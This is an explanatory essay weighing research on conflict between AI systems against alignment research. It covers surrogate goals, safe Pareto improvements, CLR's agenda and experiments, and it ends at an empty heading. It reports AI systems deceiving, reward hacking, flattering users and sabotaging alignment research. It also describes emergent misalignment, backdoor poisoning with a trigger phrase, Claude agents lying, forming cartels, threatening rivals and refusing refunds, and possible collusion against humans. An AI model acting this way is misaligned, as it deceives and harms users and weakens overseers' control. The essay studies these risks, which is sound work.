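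Let *p* be the chance that AI is aligned, *a* the risk of severe conflict if it is aligned, *m* the risk if it is misaligned, and *x* and *y* the shares of those two risks that conflict research removes. If spending the same money on alignment research would raise *p* by *d*, conflict research prevents more conflict when *p* × *a* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *y* is greater than *d* × (*m* − *a*). If *a* and *m* are equal, alignment research doesn't reduce conflict. If *a* is larger, perhaps because systems that care about suffering are better targets for threats, alignment research makes conflict more likely.

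This comparison counts only severe conflict, which favours the downside-focused side. An upside-focused person would also count the value of alignment itself. Suppose the future is worth 1 if alignment succeeds and no severe conflict follows, and 0 otherwise. On this measure, conflict research helps only in the aligned cases, where it adds 0.0014 to the expected value of the future. Raising the chance of alignment by about 0.14 percentage points would do as much good, whereas the earlier comparison required 10 points. Both comparisons make the same assumptions about how AI systems behave.

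### Leaving the problem to AI assistants

Many people who accept that aligned systems might fight still think it is too early to work on the problem. Humans with aligned AI assistants would be in a much better position than we are to design systems that cooperate, so it may be best to align the assistants first.

The objection is strongest if assistants can do far more research than people. Suppose 20 people spend two years studying conflict before capable assistants arrive, for a total of 40 researcher-years. If 1,000 assistants could each do a year of human work in a month, they would do the same amount in less than two days. The early human work would matter only if it influenced something before the assistants arrived, or changed how people used them.

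Clifton agrees that aligned assistants would help, but gives five reasons not to wait for them. AI progress in 2025 and 2026 strengthens some of these reasons and weakens others.

His first reason is that alignment may fail early, so people never have assistants they can trust. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, described AI systems that deceive people, exploit flaws in their training rewards, and flatter users so much that developers had to withdraw some models. In controlled experiments, models learned to sabotage alignment research. Such an assistant might also sabotage research on cooperation.

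This evidence makes early failure easier to believe, but it is also a reason to do more alignment research. With the original invented numbers, a lower chance of alignment doesn't change the value of conflict research, because the research reduces risk by 0.2 percentage points whether systems are aligned (10% of 2%) or misaligned (5% of 4%). Pessimism about alignment is mainly a reason to choose conflict research that would still help if alignment failed.

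Clifton also argues that aligned systems will face a bargaining problem when they design their successors. People need to understand bargaining well enough to know that these systems aren't locking in something harmful. Faster progress makes this more urgent, because AI systems may soon do much of the work of building other AI systems.

In 2026, David Demitri Africa forecast how soon researchers could hand over their work to AI systems, based on how long a task the systems can complete by themselves. In the moderate case, AI systems can do tasks of roughly a week by mid-2027, so researchers can delegate open-ended machine learning experiments but not a whole research project. In the aggressive case, researchers are mostly or entirely managing AI systems by then.

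If the moderate forecast is right, assistants will be able to run experiments on spite before they can do independent conceptual work on bargaining. But those experiments may also be more urgent, because developers have to act on the results before a misaligned system learns to play the training game.

Clifton also worries that developers might skip limited, correctable helpers and go straight to highly capable general systems. This seems less likely now. Gleave observed that reasoning models and coding agents went from niche to ubiquitous in under a year, so developers already have useful helpers. But the period between useful helpers and systems too powerful to correct could still be very short, and competition could discourage developers from using it well.

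Clifton's fourth reason, which also depends on competition, is that future systems may have to act in fast-moving environments with little time to solve cooperation problems. Gleave noted that several nations now have frontier developers. This makes intense competition more likely, which somewhat supports preparing methods in advance.

Clifton's last reason is that learning the limits of cooperation would help people plan. For example, it might show whether several rival AI powers could coexist indefinitely and how much they would waste on failed bargaining. Governments would want to know this before deciding whether to support one joint AI project or several competing ones. Rapid AI progress makes the answers more urgent but leaves less time to find them.

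By 2022, Clifton and colleagues had accepted part of the objection. They recommended prioritising research on how people should use aligned assistants to prevent conflict over questions that the assistants could answer later. This research might produce a manual for overseers on how to avoid early commitments and other irreversible mistakes. Even if assistants did nearly all the research, someone would still have to tell them which decisions to postpone.

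*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* questions whether direct research is the right response, because researchers may not have time to solve the problems that remain after alignment if powerful AI arrives soon. The essay's alternatives are to pause frontier development, to build human-level assistants first and use them to solve the problems, or to steer development so that a superintelligent system is more likely to solve them itself. A pause would give researchers more time to work on both alignment and conflict. A funder considering conflict research should therefore compare it with campaigning for a pause as well as with alignment research.

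### Who is best placed to do the work

Gloor argues that alignment researchers may be unusually well placed to reduce s-risks, because they study how advanced AI systems are designed and trained, and many of the most promising measures depend on understanding this. Most people who first worked on s-risks chose the topic because of their values, so there was no particular reason to expect them to have the right technical skills.

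He recognises that predicting the far future in detail is nearly impossible. But agents tend to keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change, so influencing the goals of the first powerful AI systems might have lasting effects even without detailed predictions. Developers could, for example, try to prevent malevolent traits or stop early systems from reasoning about distant superintelligences that might threaten them.

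Gloor doesn't think alignment research already covers conflict research. Someone who is almost certain that alignment will fail can still try to make misaligned systems less dangerous. He also finds it hard to tell whether additional alignment work raises or lowers s-risks, partly because AI companies would try to align their systems even if altruistic researchers stopped helping. He infers that additional alignment work probably affects s-risks less than the best targeted measures do. This is plausible if those measures reliably help, but their effects are uncertain too.

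It may also be too early to design good safeguards, because nobody knows exactly what the relevant AI systems will look like. If so, alignment researchers will be among the first to notice when this changes. The best use of an extra dollar might then be to pay an alignment researcher to spend some time on s-risks rather than to train a new specialist, although the researcher would have less time for alignment.

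### Critch's ranking and the mainstream case for multi-agent work

Some researchers who are mainly concerned about extinction also think alignment isn't enough. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas by how much he thought further work would help prevent risks comparable to human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was, and called all the scores "entirely subjective".

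| Research area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 3 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 |
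| Preference learning | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 |

Preference learning, which helps AI systems work out what people want, is central to much alignment research. Critch rated it low because he expected companies to use it mainly to sell products. His similar objection to alignment research in general was that progress makes powerful AI systems ready for use sooner, which leaves society less time to agree on treaties and other rules. He was also concerned that most alignment research deals with one person and one AI system, while the real world will contain many of both.

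Critch scored computational social choice, which uses algorithms to make group decisions, much higher because it deals with many people at once. But he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by interacting, only 2 out of 10. He expected companies to use it to deploy large numbers of machines that interact too quickly for society to manage safely. He thought the most useful projects get separately trained systems to cooperate in competitive settings, because this might prevent destructive conflict. However, he worried that such systems might also cooperate at the expense of humans.

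Critch therefore agrees with CLR that aligning individual systems isn't enough, but his scores aren't an endorsement of CLR's programme. He gave his highest scores to work that helps people understand AI systems and hold their developers to account. Such work could prevent some conflict, but researchers could make great progress on it without studying threats or spite.

He also disagreed with leaving questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who haven't studied these questions won't be able to tell whether the systems' answers are reasonable. This objection adds to Clifton's replies because it applies even if the systems are aligned and have plenty of time.

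A few months before publishing these scores, Critch had made the case for preparation in a longer report with Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which discussed 29 research directions without ranking them. They argued that a world with one powerful AI system serving one person or organisation probably wouldn't last, because other people would want a share of control, the system's creators might disagree about how to use it, and competitors would try to copy it.

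Critch and Krueger described an optimistic view, on which future institutions will manage the risks from interactions between AI systems by ordinary means. For example, countries signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. On a more pessimistic view, these interactions could resemble the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which competing trading algorithms contributed, but with much wider effects. Critch and Krueger didn't try to settle which view is right, but recommended preparing technical solutions in case the pessimistic one is. The Montreal example is less reassuring if AI progress leaves much less than 14 years to respond.

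The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned Critch's ranking in the comments. He argued that if AI systems reliably served their users, companies and governments could use them much as they use human staff, and systems representing different people could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that many serious problems would remain, but thought improving institutions directly would often help more than computer science. Most of their disagreement seemed to depend on the relative size of the risks, so he asked for evidence about that.

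Critch replied that giving everyone a more capable assistant doesn't automatically make society safer, and could speed up destructive competition. He wanted developers to build systems that others can see are fair and beneficial, because he doubted that existential risk could otherwise fall below 1 to 3%. He thought existential catastrophe was more likely to come from such problems than from systems that don't serve their users or creators.

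Another commenter asked why anyone would rely entirely on alignment when the alternatives were relatively neglected. Christiano said he wasn't recommending that and was trying to understand why Critch considered the alternatives so much more important even before accounting for neglectedness.

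## Bargaining proposals: what the formal results promise and where they could backfire

Conflict research is tractable only if someone has a method that could work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's most developed candidate methods are changes to how AI systems bargain. Two systems will still sometimes both refuse to back down, and the changes are meant to make the result much less terrible when that happens.

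### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed the idea at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center's example is the goal of making sure that nobody presses a certain harmless button. Suppose an AI system cares about preventing suffering, and its designers make it care about the button too. A rival that wants its resources can then threaten to press the button instead of threatening to create minds that suffer. If the system refuses and the rival carries out its threat, the rival presses the button and no one suffers as a result.

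In this invented example, the rival demands resources worth 20. The target's payoff, measured by what it really values, comes first in each pair.

| Outcome | Threat against the real goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target gives in | −20, 20 | −20, 20 |
| The threatener backs down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both hold firm | −100, −10 | 0, −1 |

Only the last row changes. If both hold firm 10% of the time, the target gains 10% × 100 = 10 on average, and the threatener gains 10% × 9 = 0.9. They don't have to agree on whether the demand was fair.

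This calculation assumes that both sides behave as they did before. The target has to respond to a threat against the button as it would to a threat of suffering. If it always refused to give in to threats against the button, the threatener would go back to threatening suffering. The threatener needs some way to verify how the target will respond, such as inspecting its code or relying on a binding commitment, and has to treat the button like the thing the target really wants to protect. The surrogate goal also must not make threats more tempting.

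That last condition fails with these numbers. If the threatener loses 10 by carrying out a threat, holding firm is better for them than backing down only when the target gives in more than a third of the time. If they lose only 1, that threshold falls to about 5%. The surrogate goal would therefore attract threateners who wouldn't otherwise have made threats.

DiGiovanni calls his way of avoiding this concession equivalence. The target gives in to a threat against the surrogate goal only as often as it would give in to a threat against its real goal that was very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. A threatener that wants the target to give in as often as before must choose a surrogate threat that would lower its own payoff by, say, 9.9 instead of 10 if carried out. Its average gain falls from 0.9 to 0.01, and its incentive to make threats barely changes, but the target still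 gains 10. If the threatener doubts that the target will respond this way, the target can compensate it for the risk by accepting surrogate threats that are less harmful for the threatener to carry out.

Even the version that takes fewer resources might benefit the target. Suppose the target originally gives in 30% of the time, losing 6 on average, and loses another 10 on average from cases where neither side backs down, for a total of 16. With the surrogate goal, it would have to give in 80% of the time to lose as much. But the threatener might use the extra resources to cause suffering, or become more willing to threaten victims that have no surrogate goal.

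### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements. These are "safe" because they leave nobody worse off, however the parties would otherwise have bargained.

In this framework, people or AI systems (the principals) send delegates to bargain for them. The delegates have default strategies, such as "never give in to threats" or "always carry out threats". Before bargaining starts, the principals change the game by giving the delegates different goals or options. If the delegates apply their default strategies to the new game, every principal does at least as well as in the original one. For example, a surrogate goal makes the target's delegate treat the pressing of a button as a loss of 100. The delegate then bargains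 as before, but its principal loses nothing if the button is pressed. For the threatener's delegate to bargain as before, it has to act as if pressing the button meant a loss of 10.

To judge an ordinary agreement, the parties often have to predict what would happen without it. Two drivers in a game of Chicken might consider tossing a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who already expects the other to swerve will refuse. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that avoids this problem. The second driver has an extra option, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving is always better for them. But the total of 8 is more than the drivers' combined payoff from any other outcome, so both could benefit if they could make binding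 promises and pay each other.

They agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and commit in advance to what they will do for each combination:

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first writes "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
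| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and receives 3 from the first. If both write "dare", a random device makes them crash 5 times in 12 and swerve otherwise, which gives each an average payoff of −2.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which doesn't change a driver's best choice, whatever the driver believes about the other. A driver who would have dared will therefore still write "dare", and both can accept the agreement without predicting who would have won. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an outsider who chooses which game other people will play, so it could also help designers compare negotiation rules that each have several possible results.

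The argument assumes that agents never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in this kind of rescaling. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, states the second assumption formally. That assumption is plausible for agents that care only about payoffs, but an AI system trained on human writing might also react to the labels, for example by bargaining differently over a button than over a hostage.

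The method also doesn't work in every game. Without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash gives the drivers a total of 6, the most they can get. An agreement can't improve any of those outcomes for one driver without hurting the other, so it must leave them unchanged. Improving only the crash would make daring more attractive and change how the drivers play. This version of Chicken therefore has no safe Pareto improvement of this kind, even if the drivers can pay each other.

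Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The drivers commit never to crash. If both write "dare", they instead take an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24. This leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash, so their incentives don't change, but they lose money instead of their cars. The outsider buys this contract in advance. If the outsider thinks each driver has a one in six chance of writing "dare", the contract is worth 24 × 1/36, or two thirds of a unit, which the drivers can share. In a dispute between the most powerful AI systems, it is hard to see who could act as the outsider or enforce the payment.

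Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players make payments or destroy some of their own payoff produced improvements substantially more often than earlier methods. Payments helped most, but they also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. Random payoffs are a reasonable way to compare the methods, but they provide little evidence about how many real threats between AI systems the methods could make harmless.

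### When rational agents would use them

Agents might refuse an agreement that benefits everyone if they think offering it would weaken their position. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked when agents that maximise their own expected payoff would be willing to use such an agreement. In their model, each agent submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before acting. The agents may be wrong about what program the other will submit.

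In the main example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, the principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield, and then no meeting takes place.

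A renegotiation program starts with the program the agent would have used anyway. If the original programs would clash and both agents' renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they act as the original programs would have. Here, both might propose the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as with its original one, provided it is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The agents' proposals change the outcome only if they match, and then both agents do at least as well as before. The proof allows for ties, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that agents renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way.

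The two assistants could still clash over which improvement to make, with one proposing the first slot and the other the second. To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one agent without hurting the other. Under a further assumption about beliefs, the agents will use programs that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, each principal gets at least 1, the payoff from giving in completely.

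An agent can safely offer this fallback because it gives the other agent no more than conceding would have, so the other gains nothing by holding out for it. If the same conditions held in the earlier threat example, the target would never lose more than 20 and the threatener would never end up below zero. Losing 20 instead of 100 would be much better for the target, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can't always count on anything better than the guarantee.

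The agents in this model know each other's payoffs, read each other's code perfectly, and choose their programs independently. In unpublished work, CLR researchers have found that the main argument doesn't seem to require independent choices, but they still need to check this. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that one of the published algorithms is flawed because it offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. He thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't confirmed it formally.

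Oesterheld has also pointed out that even if a surrogate goal improves on an agent's default strategy, it may not be the agent's best option. For example, the target of a threat might prefer to convince everyone that it never gives in. Renegotiation partly addresses this problem, because an agent can add it to any program it was going to use.

### Agreeing on a model of the dispute

Clifton's overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes another proposal, collaborative game specification, in which agents agree on an explicit model of their situation and use it to negotiate. Suppose one AI system threatens another and is 90% sure it will carry out the threat, but the target thinks there is only a 20% chance. The target might refuse a demand it would accept if it knew the threatener's true intentions. Under collaborative game specification, the two would first agree on a starting estimate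 and a list of options and payoffs. They could then apply a formal standard for choosing a deal, which is easier to agree on when both use the same model.

This addresses differences in belief, which safe Pareto improvements don't change. But Clifton acknowledges that it doesn't prevent agents from making incompatible commitments, and that its possible downsides need more research. Each side would also have a reason to argue for whichever model favours it. The proposal therefore works best if developers agree on standards before their systems enter a dispute, while safe Pareto improvements don't require a shared standard of fairness.

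### CLR's 2026 research agenda

In April 2026, DiGiovanni set out CLR's plan for turning this theory into something AI developers could use. As part of the plan, researchers will test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for one. They will also test whether models misunderstand safe Pareto improvements, reason badly about other parties' incentives, are overconfident about unsettled questions, or make high-stakes decisions without looking for better ways to bargain.

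The tests will begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents, then to more realistic simulated environments. CLR also plans to collect examples of better behaviour, perhaps by giving the models good explanations of the theory. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and isn't sure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. If the results aren't informative, CLR will concentrate on the other parts of the agenda.

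Another part is conceptual research on how people or AI systems could accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements, perhaps by removing the incentive to agree to one. For example, surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first doesn't yet care about the harmless threats it will later face, so it has less reason to keep those demands modest.

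Developers might also make an improvement impossible to carry out. Suppose they forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, and a war then kills all the humans. The system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. Alignment researchers may be less comfortable with the exception, because the rule exists to stop an AI system from deciding for itself when its values should change, and a misaligned system might claim that almost any new goal was a surrogate.

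The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) hopes to turn these scenarios into a checklist and a short case for AI companies. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, staff had begun drafting policies to propose to companies and planned to develop them into concrete requests in 2026. DiGiovanni says that for now the aim is to ask only for changes that need few resources and keep safe Pareto improvements possible, such as including good material about them in training data.

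The final part is to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research. Current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, but they help with some tasks. CLR is building a benchmark to track which tasks it can delegate to them. By default it will keep the benchmark private, because companies could use it to train models in general conceptual reasoning.

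In the comments on the agenda, a researcher who had formalised objections to surrogate goals asked for a list of scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements should help, assuming most of the research was finished. They had thought about the topic a lot but always ended up working on something else because they couldn't find a good way to make progress. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important and asked for an example of what the researcher had in mind.

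The agenda includes one worked scenario, in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI system. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, both attempt to take over without using doomsday devices. The scenario shows how the method works, but it doesn't explain who the agents are, how they came to trust each other's code, or what a developer could have done years earlier to make renegotiation possible. Funders need to estimate what share of severe conflicts the research could prevent, which is hard without these details.

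### Whether AI systems would find these methods unaided

If safe Pareto improvements benefit everyone, capable AI systems have an obvious reason to discover and use them. When a commenter asked why CLR doesn't assume that they will, DiGiovanni agreed that they probably will, but he doesn't think it is overwhelmingly likely. Early systems or their overseers might make hasty commitments that rule these methods out. AI systems might also become generally more capable without becoming careful about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, or adopt the methods only after a conflict has started. Because the conflicts could be so bad, he thinks even a modest increase in the chance of adoption would be valuable.

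Another commenter expected smart agents to agree on fair deals anyway, by following a policy that makes threatening them unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that this doesn't solve the problem behind commitment races, because a rival that expected a different policy may already have committed to a threat.

In an overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton raises the concern that misaligned AI systems may have no motivation to use better bargaining methods, while systems highly motivated to reach efficient agreements might find good methods by themselves. Research on bargaining methods therefore matters most for systems that want to avoid conflict but would make an avoidable mistake, such as committing too early. There may be many such systems, especially if competition forces them to act quickly, but they are only some of the systems that might fight.

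Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the research's importance. Suppose severe conflict would occur 10% of the time if no AI system used these methods, and that the methods would prevent all of it. If AI systems would use them 90% of the time without the research, the remaining risk is 1%, and research that gets the methods used in a tenth of the remaining cases lowers that risk by 0.1 percentage points. If AI systems would use them only half the time, the same success rate lowers the risk by 0.5 points. CLR concedes that AI systems will probably use the methods anyway, which is a good reason to expect a smaller benefit from the research, even if it goes well.

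### How promoting them could backfire

An AI system that expects conflict to be harmless may demand more, much as a driver with good insurance may take more risks. If it meets a rival that doesn't use safe Pareto improvements, its higher demands could cause a destructive conflict. Suppose such conflicts occur in 5% of encounters when AI systems make modest demands and 20% when they make high ones. Suppose also that systems start making high demands because they expect safe Pareto improvements to protect them, and that these prevent all the damage when both sides use them. Promoting safe Pareto improvements then reduces the overall risk only if both sides use them in more than three quarters of encounters, and increases it if they do so in fewer.

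Rivals may foresee the higher demands and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure them. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its rival hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival wouldn't take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival wouldn't. It meets the first condition but fails the second, because it demands more when it expects the protection. CLR hasn't settled whether the second condition is necessary, and developers might have to plan the order of an AI system's decisions more carefully to meet it.

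Training AI systems to keep their options open could also backfire by making them delay commitments that would have supported a safe Pareto improvement, as the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) warns in the version of its agenda posted for effective altruists. CLR therefore plans to look for narrow mistakes in reasoning rather than change models' general bargaining behaviour. It also has to consider that AI systems with better ways to reach agreements might use them to collude against humans.

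Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other commitments, so waiting for a complete theory could mean missing the opportunity. But developers who act before researchers understand how the methods affect demands might cause some of the conflicts they hoped to prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to spend part of 2026 studying how its proposals could backfire and which developments would show that it was safe to act on them.

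## Experiments and incidents with interacting AI agents

Real AI systems differ greatly from the idealised agents in the formal bargaining results, so funders also need to know whether these systems get into conflict in practice, what makes them prone to it, and whether newer systems are better at ending it.

### Separately trained agents that prefer different deals

Early experiments used small AI agents that learned simple games by trial and error. A standard test was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Several learning algorithms could cooperate in this game. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argued that this game is unusually easy because it has only one obvious cooperative outcome. The team, which included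 several CLR researchers, studied games with more than one such outcome.

In one of these games, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach has the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for whoever is worse off. Tossing a coin gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs. Each choice follows from a reasonable standard of fairness, but if one agent always plays Bach and the other always plays Stravinsky, both get nothing.

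To imitate companies that develop AI separately, the researchers paired agents from different training runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, these agents typically cooperated. In the concert game and a second coin game with several fair outcomes, they did slightly worse when they had learned the same standard of fairness and much worse when they had learned different ones. In the second coin game, some agents punished opponents for following a different impartial standard because they mistook it for cheating.

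Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch standards. If such an agent detects that its opponent is following a different standard, it picks again from its own list of acceptable ones. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. But opponents could exploit them, because an agent that accepts two standards will follow whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. A developer who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, and if every developer does so, the agents will clash again.

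These agents were tiny by today's standards, and each knew exactly what the other wanted. The experiments show that learning to cooperate in one kind of game doesn't guarantee success in another, but they are weak evidence about how often language models would fail to cooperate, since language models can explain their reasoning and have learned a great deal about how people settle disputes.

### Malicious personas from narrow training

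CLR's recent experiments are mostly about how an AI system might develop the goal of causing harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models can become broadly malicious after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code became more likely to promote anti-human views in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

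CLR contributed to that paper and to a follow-up by Taylor and colleagues, who produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. This result is more worrying in one respect, because few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but a model might learn to reward hack during ordinary training.

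Fine-tuning a model on examples that show no bad behaviour can also lead it to give some misaligned answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found this in a model fine-tuned on statements of unusual taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not in one fine-tuned on popular tastes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) considers malicious personas especially concerning from an s-risk perspective. A persona is a character that a model adopts across many situations. A malicious AI system might cause suffering for its own sake, and might welcome an excuse to carry out a threat. CLR also finds personas useful for predicting how training will generalise. If a model picks up a whole character from a few examples, researchers can ask what that character would do in untested situations.

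Tan and colleagues, many of them at CLR, developed a simple countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, they put a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example. When they later remove the instruction, the model shows much less of the trait. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

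The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes, and in all three cases the model later gave far fewer misaligned answers. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less. In a further test that supports this, an instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not.

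The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, so the method kept a narrow fault from spreading but didn't remove it. Inoculation can also protect against deliberate poisoning of the training data. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 examples in which a secret trigger phrase came before insecure code. A model fine-tuned on this mixture gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained the trigger. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly reduced the effect, so developers may not need to know the trigger.

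Wichers and colleagues developed the method at about the same time, in a paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one test, the training feedback favoured answers that were both playful and brief, though only the playfulness was wanted. When the model was asked for brevity during training, it became almost as playful as it did under ordinary training, but hardly any briefer. Real training feedback often has this kind of flaw, so the result suggests that developers could use inoculation even when they can't correct the feedback.

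*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but notes that restoring or paraphrasing the original instruction brings the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues measured this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In one experiment, fine-tuning led models to identify as Hitler and to give misaligned answers 11% of the time. The researchers then inoculated models with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. Without any instruction, these models never identified as Hitler and gave misaligned answers 2% of the time. With some other instructions, they gave misaligned answers 13% of the time, and when the researchers restored the original instruction, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time.

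A developer who tested the model only under ordinary conditions would therefore have thought the misalignment was almost gone. After inoculation with a different instruction, even a request to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant significantly increased the rate of misaligned answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction brings back more of the bad behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation instruction produces. Similarity in internal state predicted the effect better than similarity in wording.

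For s-risks, the main limitation of all this work is that researchers mostly asked the models questions and counted the misaligned answers. A model that says it would like to rule over humans may not be willing to give up anything to hurt them, and these experiments did not test whether it would fight a rival over something they both wanted. To cause suffering on a vast scale, a malicious persona would also have to survive further training, gain power and want that particular kind of harm. The experiments do show that malice can arise by accident, which makes it more plausible that such a persona could emerge in the first place.

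### Whether competition teaches spite

Competition is another possible source of malice. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. CLR has investigated whether models that learn by playing such games become spiteful in other situations, but had not published the work as of its 2025 review. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and humans, has given CLR a grant for a related project. In that project, CLR studies whether a model that has seen many examples of spiteful behaviour early in training is more likely to adopt spite as a goal when it later learns by trial and error.

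The question matters in practice because developers have reasons unrelated to conflict to train models this way. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes training language models to reason better by having them play zero-sum games against themselves. If this worked well and also taught spite, many companies might adopt it before anyone noticed the spite.

Researchers testing for spite would need to distinguish it from competitiveness. Suppose they let a trained model choose between giving both players 5 points and getting 4 itself while the other player gets none. A model that chooses the second option gives up 1 point to deprive the other player of 5, but it may only be trying to win. The researchers could then repeat the test with a bystander who isn't competing for anything. If the model still gives up a point to hurt the bystander, spite is a much better explanation.

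*neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy in language models, describes a game in which Alibaba's model Qwen-3-30B started by cooperating. After its opponent made an aggressive move, the model gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. The study calls this spite-driven, but the model could also have been retaliating, which people often consider fair.

There is better evidence that training can teach models to make threats. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses, Anthropic's Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, says that Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic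 removed both at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

These threats were probably a way to make money, not an end in themselves. They still matter for s-risks, because CLR worries about threats from agents that don't care about suffering as well as from those that enjoy it. The case is also mildly encouraging, since the company found the behaviour and could remove it. But a company whose agents keep losing money to manipulative rivals will want to bring back some version of the training to resist hostile agents.

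### Cooperation between language models in simple games

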